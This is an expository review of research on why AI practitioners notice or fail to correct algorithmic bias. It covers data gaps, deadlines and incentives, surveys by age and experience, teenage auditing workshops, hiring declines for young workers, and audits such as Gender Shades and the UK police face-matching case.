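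Poor data make the problem harder to solve. In *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2019), Holstein and colleagues interviewed practitioners and surveyed 267 of them. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary, academic researchers concentrated on algorithms and measures of fairness, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting data and with auditing models when they had little demographic information. Data problems were also the most common obstacle in the 2025 interviews, where 12 of the 26 participants mentioned them. One participant could see only about 40% of the data from organisations such as banks. Another had too few records of women and dark-skinned people, so the company had a team create and label its own data.

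More records will not help a team compare groups if none of the records show who belongs to which group. Some companies guess, for example by inferring gender from first names, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Take the hiring model described earlier, which selects 80% of qualified applicants from group A and 60% from group B. Suppose that there are equal numbers of qualified applicants in each group, that the company guesses the group correctly for 80% of them, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the model's decisions. The applicants whom it assigns to each group will then have these selection rates:

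- "group A": 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%
- "group B": 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%

The gap appears to be 12 points but is really 20. Someone who had correctly noticed the bias could find that the company's own figures made it seem much less serious.

### Deadlines, incentives and ownership

Practitioners often notice bias but do not correct it because other goals come first. In the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, 16 of the 26 participants left fairness out of decisions that involved performance, usability or deadlines. Six treated it as negotiable, and four called it a core value. When participants had to choose between fairness and adding a missing feature, 16 chose the feature, and one described fairness as "a cherry on top of the cake".

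Only one participant named lack of time as an obstacle to applying fairness. This may be because people feel short of time only for work they are expected to do. A software developer said their project had involved no trade-off between fairness and features because nobody had asked for fairness. A manager said fairness would get low priority unless it was an explicit product requirement. If this explanation is right, a longer schedule alone would not help much, because teams could spend the extra weeks on accuracy or features.

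Even practitioners who took fairness seriously did not always have the power to delay a release. Some said they would extend the deadline if they could not guarantee fairness. Another would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness problems remained. In that case the team has noticed and reported the bias, but whether anyone corrects it depends on the customer.

Older research describes similar conflicts. Boufaied and colleagues list Holstein and colleagues and Rakova and colleagues (2021) among the researchers who found that companies put business goals first and treated fairness as optional or as something to do when there was time. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed account. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who had worked at technology companies on responsible AI, a broad term for efforts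 to find and prevent harm from AI, including fairness work.

These interviewees usually found their colleagues friendly and willing to help in principle. But product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers set launch dates. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious change could delay its launch. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

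Company targets also discouraged people from raising problems. Employees' prospects depended on goals such as revenue or monthly users, and rarely on fairness. One intern had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, and never saw evidence that strong. Engineers given tools for comparing a model's results across groups asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%. Often there was no agreed answer, so they could not show they had met a target even if they did the work.

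It was often unclear who was responsible for correcting bias. Some product teams saw it as somebody else's problem and tried to pass all the work to ethics staff, who did not know the model as well as its builders did. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because such issues rarely came up, although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The ten came from the researchers' own networks and are not a representative sample, but the replies fit the other accounts.

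Senior managers still seem to play a small part. Only four of the 26 participants in the 2025 interviews said that managers or other leaders helped to interpret fairness requirements, while nine named technical staff or subject experts. For the doctoral thesis *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners. Many said that their organisations did little to enforce ethical standards. They also described pressure to put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection.

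The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had no authority of their own, so they had to rely on persuasion. One found out who had the most influence on each team before presenting results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Reorganisations were frequent; one intern had three bosses in three months. They undid some of this work by separating people who had built up trust.

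Ethics staff spent more time with interested teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. Whether a company corrected a biased model could therefore depend on which team built it, and indifferent teams may have needed the most help. Outside experts also struggle to get results. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

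### When testers find more than managers want

Companies have since given more attention to red-teaming. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. Only two tested specifically for racial and religious bias. Most of the interviews therefore concern other harms, such as security flaws and false information, but they show how organisations respond when someone finds a fault.

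Red-teamers usually started late. Eleven interviewees said their organisations brought them in after building the software, and four said this sometimes happened just before release. By then, fixing a serious fault could mean rebuilding part of the system. One tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team interrupted the sensors behind a weather prediction system and produced fake disaster reports. Managers initially thought the reports might be good publicity, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop.

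Some organisations also limited what testers could look for. A tester at a social media company checked whether an AI system's comments contained words from a fixed list. A government project used a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, and testers wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. People who have experienced prejudice may recognise an insult that contains no banned words, but they have little chance to use that knowledge if their job is to check for listed words. A company could therefore hire diverse testers and still miss most of what they could notice.

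Regulation did not always help. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry on AI safety. It expected regulators to pursue only the worst offender, and thought that being the safest would make its service less attractive to customers. The engineer described only one company, so it is unclear how common this strategy is.

### Who does the extra work

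Ren and colleagues also review earlier research and write that responsible AI work often falls disproportionately on marginalised people, who volunteer for it and rarely advance their careers by doing so. They add that managers may not recognise tasks such as bias audits and fairness reviews as real work, and that the people who do them can burn out. In another study they cite, teams treated ethics duties as low-status chores and frequently gave them to women or other under-represented members.

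One of their two sources for the claim about careers, the study by Ali and colleagues, supports it less firmly than this wording suggests. Ali's team did not count who did the work or compare people's promotions. Most of the interviewees had held jobs in responsible AI, so they were not simply volunteers helping out alongside other work. About 60% were men and about half were white, but the researchers had deliberately looked for a varied group, so these figures can't show who does such work across the industry.

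The interviews are better evidence about the risks of speaking up. Ayesha (a pseudonym), a Black woman, said people from marginalised groups were the most committed to the work because their own experience of discrimination made it feel more urgent. She often felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible happening. Some of the hostility she met in professional settings reminded her of racist and misogynistic discussions online, but she felt she had to answer it diplomatically.

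Many interviewees also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as an example of what could happen to people like her. Staff who were not marginalised also faced risks. One white man, who had started the work on AI ethics at his company, left because he feared he would have to become a whistleblower and would have no protection.

As in the earlier example of independent reviewers, these risks could cancel out the benefit of having people who notice more. Nobody has measured how often practitioners keep quiet about bias, but someone who expects to be blamed for a delay and to gain nothing from a fairer model has good reason to. Red-teamers may find it especially hard to insist on a correction because many of them are junior.

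Managers can also create an unequal load in how they assign tasks. A woman in the study by Ren and colleagues said that her company's red team was originally mostly men. Some of them complained that checking AI-generated pornography affected their health or sex lives, and managers gradually gave all of this work to women. This suggests that some managers took men's distress more seriously than women's. However, the account comes mainly from one woman, and the study included only one other, so it does not show how common the practice is.

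Unequal assignments also make it harder to judge who is better at noticing bias. If a company gives most of its fairness checks to women, they will report most of the bias even if they are no better than men at recognising it. Researchers who count the problems each person reports would also need to know how much time each person had at work to look for them.

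## Evidence about age and early careers

Most of the evidence about younger practitioners comes from surveys, and a single survey cannot show whether a difference between younger and older people comes from age, generation or career stage.

### Why one survey cannot separate age from generation

Suppose a 2026 survey finds that bias is a leading concern for 60% of practitioners aged 25 and 40% of those aged 45. Concern may fall by one percentage point with each year of age, or people may keep the same views for life, with concern one point higher for each later year of birth. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because all its 25-year-olds were born at about the same time.

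A second survey in 2036 might seem to settle the question, since the two explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Aged 25 in 2036 | Aged 35 in 2036 | Aged 45 in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern falls with age | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Later generations are more concerned | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Concern falls with age, but everyone's rises by 10 points over the decade | 70% | 60% | 50% |

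The last two rows are identical, so a scandal or a new law that made everyone more concerned would produce the same results as a difference between generations. More surveys can't separate these explanations, because a person's age always equals the year of the survey minus their year of birth. Researchers have to assume something from outside the data, such as that nothing changed everyone's views over the decade.

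Career stage is easier to separate from age, because people enter the profession at different ages. A survey that records both age and experience can compare 45-year-olds who are new to the profession with 45-year-olds who have worked in it for 20 years. But the experienced group includes only people who stayed. If people who care about bias are more likely to quit, veterans will seem less concerned even if nobody's views changed.

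### The search for direct evidence

No published study appears to have compared the bias in models built by younger and older practitioners for the same task, or counted how much bias each group caught. The bootcamp students in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment had an average of only 1.2 years of work experience, so the results mainly describe beginners and can't show whether they do better than experienced practitioners. AbdElazim and colleagues' exploratory finding that more senior people showed more bias when cleaning data is the closest thing to a result in favour of junior staff.

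Some existing data could show whether programmers' intentions to correct bias differ by age, though not whether their actions do. Román Almánzar and colleagues asked 263 programmers whether they intended to correct bias and recorded their ages, but reported no comparison by age. There were 110 programmers under 35 and 153 who were older. By the same rough calculation as for Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, comparing groups of this size would probably detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations or more.

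### Surveys by experience and generation

Surveys of practitioners give little reason to expect newcomers to care more about ethics. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in late 2024 for *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025). About three-quarters had experience developing AI. Participants rated their familiarity with nine ethical principles, including fairness, and those with AI experience also rated how often they considered such principles at work. Both scales ran from 1 to 5.

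The researchers divided experience of AI development into four bands, from one to two years up to more than ten. Moving from the lowest band to the highest was associated with a rise of about 0.22 points in familiarity and 0.06 points in how often people considered ethics. Neither result was statistically significant. The margin of error for how often people considered ethics runs from about 0.3 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so the survey rules out a large advantage for either newcomers or veterans but not a small one. That estimate also compares people who know the principles and regulations equally well, so it leaves out any increase that comes from experience teaching people about them.

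Baldwin and colleagues also searched about 150 characteristics, including age group and experience, for the best predictors of how often people considered ethics. The best predictors were familiarity with the principles, a positive view of regulation and familiarity with an American executive order on AI, but not age or experience. The survey could detect some demographic differences, since women with AI experience reported more familiarity with the principles than men did (p = 0.0003). But it excluded people in their first two years of work, the newcomers of most interest here.

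An earlier survey offers slight evidence in favour of experience. Baldwin and colleagues report that Pant, Hoda and other researchers surveyed 100 AI developers and found that the more experienced ones said they were more aware of AI ethics, but not that they built fairer models.

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners and asked about their generation as well as their experience. Of the respondents, 27% belonged to Generation Z and 40% were millennials; 14% were data scientists. Just over half said that their employer's software raised ethical concerns, most often about privacy. The researchers tested whether answers varied with personal characteristics, and they did not report a significant difference by generation on any question.

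Answers varied with experience on three questions: whether the software had ethical problems, what teams gave priority to, and how often people's objections affected the final product. The statistical test shows that the groups differed but not which scored higher, and the written results don't give the direction either. The researchers also ran so many tests that they should expect several significant results by chance. Over half the sample were white men from richer countries or Black women from poorer ones, mainly South Africa. Most personal characteristics were linked to where people lived, so a difference by experience could partly be a difference between countries.

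Olson and colleagues also asked about ethics training. About 45% of respondents said that their employer had definitely discussed ethical issues when they joined, and 14% said it had definitely not. The researchers report that answers differed by country, gender and race, but not by generation or experience. If recent improvements in workplace training had benefited younger staff, their answers might have differed from those of older staff, although the question covered ethics in general rather than bias in particular.

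### How computing students think about fairness

Newcomers may bring ideas about fairness from their degrees. In *Perception of fairness in algorithmic decisions* (2022), Kleanthous, Kasinidou and colleagues gave 99 students in fields close to algorithm development three scenarios in which an algorithm made a decision. The students rated their agreement with statements about fairness and justice.

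The students tended to define a fair algorithm as one that uses objective factors, and to see sensitive attributes such as gender or ethnicity as the most likely cause of unfairness. But they didn't always consider a decision fair, even when the algorithm had used appropriate factors. Their trust in a system depended strongly on whether they thought it was fair.

It is risky for a data scientist to start by defining fairness as the use of objective factors, because an objective fact such as length of service can reflect past unfairness, and a hiring model that uses it can repeat that unfairness. The students' mixed reactions suggest that many of them sensed the definition was incomplete, but recognising that a decision seems unfair is easier than finding the cause in a dataset.

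Because Kleanthous and colleagues studied only students, their results can't show whether experienced developers have better or worse ideas about fairness. Kleanthous and Kasinidou later repeated the exercise with 150 people connected to the law (*Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision Making*). That allows a comparison between lawyers and computer scientists, but not between age groups.

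### Teenagers as auditors

*Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of young people looking for bias, but its participants were too young for most jobs in AI. In two-hour workshops, 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, 15 of them girls, tried to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions. To break a system, they had to get an output that they considered wrong, disagreed with or thought could harm someone.

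All of them succeeded, often with knowledge that an adult tester might lack. Two girls at separate tables tested the image generator with "brain rot", a slang term that one said only people her age used. Others tried jokes popular on TikTok that week. But much of their knowledge was unrelated to their age. A girl who crocheted noticed that the stitches in a generated garment were impossible, and another noticed that a picture showed the wrong species of shark.

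Few of the teenagers thought of social bias without help. When the researchers first asked how AI could harm people, the teenagers mentioned false information, lost jobs and too much reliance on AI. Only one brought up bias, and she was recalling an example the same researchers had shown her more than six months earlier.

After the first round of tests, the researchers gave a 15-minute lesson on bias. They showed examples such as an image search for "secretary" that returned mostly white women, and asked the teenagers how biased AI could harm people. The teenagers then tested the same three systems again, for about half as long.

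| Share of each round | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Tests related to identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 11.4% | 48.4% |
| Tests of controversial topics | 28.9% | 14.1% |
| Tests of facts | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| Tests of generational trends | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| Problems found that involved harmful bias | 34.5% | 69.7% |
| Problems found that involved misinformation | 40.0% | 22.7% |

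These percentages fit totals of 114 tests before the lesson and 64 after it, so the number related to identity rose from 13 to 31 even though the second round was shorter. In the final activity, the teenagers used a tool to compare the images from two prompts side by side. One teenager entered "soccer player" and "ballet dancer" and got mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second. The researchers agreed that there was harm in 19 of the 20 reports the teenagers wrote with the tool.

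The lesson changed what the teenagers looked for, but it may not have made them better at finding it. They had just seen examples about race and gender, so they may have assumed the researchers wanted more of the same. No group did the second round without the lesson, so practice could also explain some of the change. The additional tests about identity partly replaced other tests. Solyst and colleagues warn that such guidance can narrow what young people look for, when one reason to involve them is that they find things adults would not think of.

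The workshops also had no adults for comparison. The researchers recruited partly through after-school technology programmes, and at least 14 of the 17 participants had some experience with computing, so other teenagers might have found less.

These results are more useful for deciding who should test a company's products than for deciding whom it should hire. A 15-year-old knows how 15-year-olds use a chatbot or search engine and what their slang means. By the time that person is a 24-year-old data scientist, the slang will have changed and other teenagers will be using the product. Whatever the age of its engineers, the company can keep its knowledge current by paying teenagers to test the product, with safeguards against upsetting content. If 15 minutes of examples can redirect a teenager's attention, they might do the same for a 50-year-old, though this study did not test that.

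### Whether junior staff can act on what they see

A new recruit who notices bias usually needs someone more senior to approve a correction. Wang's case for Generation Z depends on such support, but Olson and colleagues' survey suggests that many practitioners at all levels lack it. Olson and colleagues put the following questions only to the 123 people who had reported ethical problems in their employer's software, and a few people skipped some questions.

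| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Rarely or never able to intervene on noticing a problem | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| Rarely or never gave their view to more senior colleagues | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Gave their view, but it rarely or never influenced the product | 31 of 116 (27%) |

People who spoke to senior colleagues more often also said that their views had more influence (a correlation of 0.585). Olson and colleagues suggest that people may stop speaking up when managers ignore them. Some people may also have more influence to begin with, and so more reason to speak. Either explanation suggests that a recruit with little standing might speak up less.

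*Power and Play* (2024) examined how teams discuss the ethics of AI, both in a game designed for the purpose and in their ordinary work. Participants chose which issues to raise, and how to raise them, based on how much power they thought the others had and how open to criticism the others seemed. They could be less willing to criticise when their boss was there or when they did not know a colleague's views. Both conditions probably apply most to new employees, who know few of their colleagues' views and have a boss in most meetings. This is an inference, because the study did not measure the effect of being new.

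Fear of the consequences extends beyond meetings. People who agreed to talk to Ali and colleagues about ethics work in technology companies were often nervous about being recorded, quoted or identified, especially if they still worked in the industry. Many of them had chosen ethics work as a career, and a junior engineer without such a role has even less protection. Malone-Gawu describes a heavy emotional burden on practitioners who regularly raise fairness concerns, particularly when they feel alone in doing so. She recommends building ethical checks into the normal development process so that they don't depend on one person's determination.

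Senior employees still face some of these problems, as the accounts of ethics staff without a vice president's support showed. But a company that expects its newest employees to correct bias is relying on people who usually have little authority and few allies. They would need to notice considerably more bias than their senior colleagues do to make up for having less influence, and there is no good evidence that they do.

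### Fewer jobs for new recruits

New recruits can reduce bias only if companies hire them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. They focused on the occupations most exposed to AI, which have many tasks that AI can do or speed up. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs since generative AI became widespread, after accounting for changes that affected a whole company.

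The gap has since grown. In August 2026, the same researchers reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* that young people's employment fell by about 11% in highly exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15% lower a year earlier. The original 13% was calculated differently, so it isn't comparable with these figures. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Companies seem to have cut young people's employment mainly by hiring fewer of them, rather than by dismissing more.

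Software development is one of the occupations most exposed to AI. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks payroll data, showed that employment since late 2022 had fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among those slightly older, and grown among the rest. Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace* reports a 20% fall for the youngest developers by July 2025. These figures do not cover data scientists separately, though the two occupations share many tasks.

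AI may not have caused the whole decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and note that the gap shrinks after accounting for education and that some of the differences began before people used generative AI widely. The gap is also larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening after interest rates peaked. The dashboard includes only companies with five years of payroll records, so it leaves out new start-ups, which may be hiring some of the young developers that older companies aren't hiring.

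The decline could also make new recruits less diverse. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 65% of women aged 22 to 25 in the sample worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022, compared with about 51% of men. Since then, employment in the most exposed group has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men, or roughly 15% and 8% over three and a half years. But young women's employment also grew more slowly than young men's in the least exposed jobs, so AI probably explains only part of the difference. The figures cover every occupation in each group, including customer service, so we can't tell from them what happened among AI developers alone.

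The effect on the makeup of a typical team has been moderate so far. If 20 of a company's 100 practitioners are aged 22 to 25, and their number falls by 19% while the number of older staff stays the same, the young group's share drops from 20% to about 17%. A team would still have young members, but there would be fewer of them, and they might find it harder to get another job if they annoyed a manager.

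How much the decline in hiring matters also depends on why younger staff have an advantage, if they have one. A long decline would do most damage if the advantage came from being young, because companies would then need a constant supply of new recruits. If it came from belonging to a particular generation, companies would keep it among the people they have already hired, and if it came from recent training, they could give that training to their existing staff.

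## Audits and incident records of deployed systems

A fairness failure occurs when a deployed system treats or serves a group worse without good reason. Unlike laboratory tasks and surveys, records of these failures can show who found a fault in a real product, what caused it and what got it fixed. In the most famous case, two Black women audited face analysis software. Their audit is probably the best single example of people noticing bias against their own group.

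### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested how often commercial software mistook women for men or men for women. They collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries whose parliaments had many women. A dermatologist rated each face on a six-point skin-type scale, and the researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the last three "darker". In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++.

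The table shows the share of each group's faces that the software misclassified. (The paper defines its error rate differently, but the figures are consistent only with this meaning.)

| Software | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

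The full size of the differences appears only when error rates are broken down by gender and skin tone together. Microsoft's error rate differed by 8 percentage points between women and men and by 12 between darker and lighter faces, but by 21 between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

Some of the African photos were lower quality than the Nordic ones, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members and consistent photos. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other errors.

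The companies did not disclose their training data, so the cause is uncertain. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the data included too few faces with the features or styles common among darker-skinned women. Poor testing could also have hidden the fault. In IJB-A, a US government collection of faces for testing such software, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. If IBM's software had made errors at the rates in the table on a collection with that mix, its overall error rate would have been:

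0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% = 5.1%

That is less than half the 12.1% that Buolamwini and Gebru measured with their more balanced photos.

### Which companies improved

Buolamwini shared the results with the companies. IBM promised a new version with a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy on darker-skinned women, according to Business Standard (2018). *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. By then, all three original companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

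| Software | Gap between best and worst groups, 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 points |

IBM's software improved much less than the company had promised. IBM's own test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the repeat audit gave 17.0%. IBM had counted only the faces that its software classified with at least 99% confidence, which left out many of the difficult ones.

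The results suggest that naming companies publicly pushed them to act, since the two that the first audit had not named did worse. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving. IBM and Microsoft mainly credited more varied training data. Microsoft also mentioned more diverse hiring, but seven months is too short for new recruits to have changed much. Improving the data also created a problem, because IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photos without asking the people in them.

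### What Buolamwini's experience contributed

Buolamwini has said that when she was a student at MIT, face-tracking software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. The experience gave her a reason to ask how well such products worked for people like her, which none of the three companies had reported. But to find out, she and Gebru also had to assemble the photos, obtain reliable labels and compare the right groups. This fits standpoint theory's distinction between occupying a social position and actively working on the problems that come with it.

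As Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge, US government testers had already reported in 2015 that gender classification software did worse on women. A 2012 study had found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. The new audit measured accuracy by gender and skin type together, which revealed the worst errors.

People who expect younger people to reduce bias can also cite the follow-up. Its first author, Deb Raji, was a fourth-year engineering student who did the work as a summer intern (Do, 2019). However, Raji had an existing method and set of photos to use, and did not need a product manager's permission to report the results.

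One case shows that personal experience can lead someone to discover serious bias, but not how often it does. Nobody counts the people with relevant experience who worked on a biased product and missed the fault, or noticed it and kept quiet. The case also does not show that a more diverse team at one of the companies would have found the problem before release. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division, but she and Buolamwini tested the company's product from outside, as a customer could.

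### How face analysis performs now

Face recognition checks whether two photos show the same person, which is a different task from guessing someone's gender. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, reported that most face recognition algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persisted in NIST's latest results, even as the leading developers changed.

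In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST gives different causes for the two main kinds of error. Software often misses a true match because of a poor photo, such as one that underexposes dark skin or was taken from the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches occur even with excellent photos, sometimes because the training data included too few people from a group. Better lighting can therefore reduce missed matches but does little about false ones, which are the greater danger when police search for a suspect.

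Progress has been better in software that estimates people's ages. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and demographic gaps were falling in the newest algorithms as of May 2026. But organisations can keep using old software for years after better versions appear, so tests of the newest algorithms may make deployed systems look fairer than they are.

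### A fault that British police knew about

British police forces can compare a suspect's photo with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software scores the similarity of each pair of faces and returns those above a threshold. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The National Physical Laboratory had found this when it tested the system for the Home Office.

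Eastern Eye reported the laboratory's false positive rates at one of the lower thresholds. A false positive here means the software returns a match for someone who is not in the database.

| Person in the photo | False positive rate | Expected number in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black woman | 9.9% | 990 |

The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Those percentages include correct and incorrect matches, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost.

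The public learned of the bias more than a year later. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, Britain's data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says has no statistically significant bias, and expected to start using it in 2026. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match.

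The bias came partly from the algorithm and partly from the threshold that police chose. Engineers with more varied backgrounds might have caught it before the police began using the software. But by late 2024 the people in charge knew about the bias and had a partial remedy, which they dropped because it made the system less useful to them.

### Failures in shops, health care and hiring

Other failures come mainly from how people use a system's output. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police treating possible matches as grounds for arrest when they should have investigated further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken match. In one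 case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Either a more accurate algorithm or a check of the video might have prevented her arrest.

The Federation of American Scientists also describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted or searched innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. They banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, which stopped the harm but did not make the software fairer.

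American hospitals used software to decide which patients needed extra help, and in 2019 academic researchers found that it gave white patients priority over sicker Black patients. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software scored Black patients as needing less help. The researchers then worked with the developer on a prediction target that included health as well as cost. Someone who knew how hard it can be for Black patients to get care might have questioned the original target, and so might a health economist of any background.

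The cause of bias is often harder to establish in hiring. Bano and Zowghi describe a lawsuit that accuses the software company Workday of screening out applicants because of age, disability or race, which the company denies. In 2025 they simulated recruitment with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The models produced 300 profiles of software engineers for four jobs, recommended candidates and generated pictures of the preferred candidates. Both models favoured male profiles, particularly for senior jobs, and their pictures tended to show younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned people. Bano and Zowghi attribute these results to patterns in language, images and employment records, so the training data is the likely cause.

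Outside researchers, testers and regulators found most of these faults, and ordinary users exposed the bias in Twitter's photo cropping. The public rarely hears about faults that product teams correct before release, so these cases leave out any successes that diverse teams have had in catching bias early.

### Does almost half of AI incidents involving diversity mean that teams are to blame?

Incident databases cover many more cases but have the same gap. Bano and Zowghi write that almost half of the AI incidents in a review they worked on involved a diversity or inclusion issue. That review, *AI for All* (Shams, Zowghi and Bano, 2024), covered all 551 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of July 2023 and the first 310 of 575 in another collection, AIAAIC. Both databases consist largely of cases that reached the news.

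| Classification | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Related to diversity and inclusion | 189 (34.3%) | 144 (46.5%) |
| Not related | 282 (51.2%) | 116 (37.4%) |
| More information required | 80 (14.5%) | 50 (16.1%) |

"Almost half" is correct only for the second database. Across both, the share is 333 of 861, or 39%. Race was the most common attribute in both, with 78 incidents in the first and 62 in the second. The next most common was gender in the first, with 60 incidents, and age in the second, with 40.

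One researcher classified the incidents using a series of questions. If an incident affected people and its description explicitly mentioned an attribute such as gender, religion, location or political ideology, it counted as related to diversity and inclusion. This is a much looser test than one for algorithmic bias, because it doesn't require evidence that the system treated one group worse. If the description mentioned no attribute but suggested unfairness, the incident went into the "more information" category.

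The incidents were also difficult to classify. A second researcher independently classified the first 100 and disagreed with the first researcher on 26. They settled these by discussion. The first researcher then reviewed the whole database again and changed 45 classifications. The team changed another 17 after consulting seven outside participants, six of whom also joined focus groups. The process was careful, but another team could reasonably arrive at a different total.

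Even a perfect count would not show that diverse teams could have prevented the incidents, because "diversity issue" here describes the people a system affected, not the people who built it. The public version of the data names each system's alleged developer and user but does not describe the team. Even if it did, the number of incidents would also depend on how many products each kind of team builds. If mostly male teams build 80 of every 100 products, mixed teams build the other 20, and 10% of each group's products lead to an incident, mostly male teams will be responsible for eight of the ten incidents even though the make-up of the team made no difference.

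Bano and Zowghi attribute the incidents to a lack of variety in training data and to neglect of diversity and inclusion during development and deployment. Both explanations are plausible, but Shams and colleagues did not classify causes systematically. They describe their review as a first step towards finding causes, and its insights as preliminary without a thorough causal analysis.

### Ordinary coding choices on Kaggle

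Researchers can identify technical causes more precisely when they have the code. In *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, Biswas and Rajan (2020) tested 40 top-rated models from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code and enter competitions. The models, eight for each of five datasets, predicted credit risk, income, responses to bank marketing, loan repayment and survival on the Titanic.

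Biswas and Rajan found that all 40 models showed bias on most of the seven measures they used. Models trained on the same dataset tended to have similar biases, which suggests that the data was a major cause. But some of these models differed noticeably, and Biswas and Rajan traced the differences to four choices by developers.

| Choice | Models compared | Difference in bias |
|---|---|---|
| What to maximise when tuning the model | Two credit models, one tuned to find as many good risks as possible and the other to be right when it predicted a good risk | Total bias by sex of 0.12 for the first and 0.60 for the second |
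| How much weight to give a rare outcome | Two loan models, one of which gave the rarer outcome more weight | The weighted model favoured women by 4.6 points, and the other favoured men by 0.6 points |
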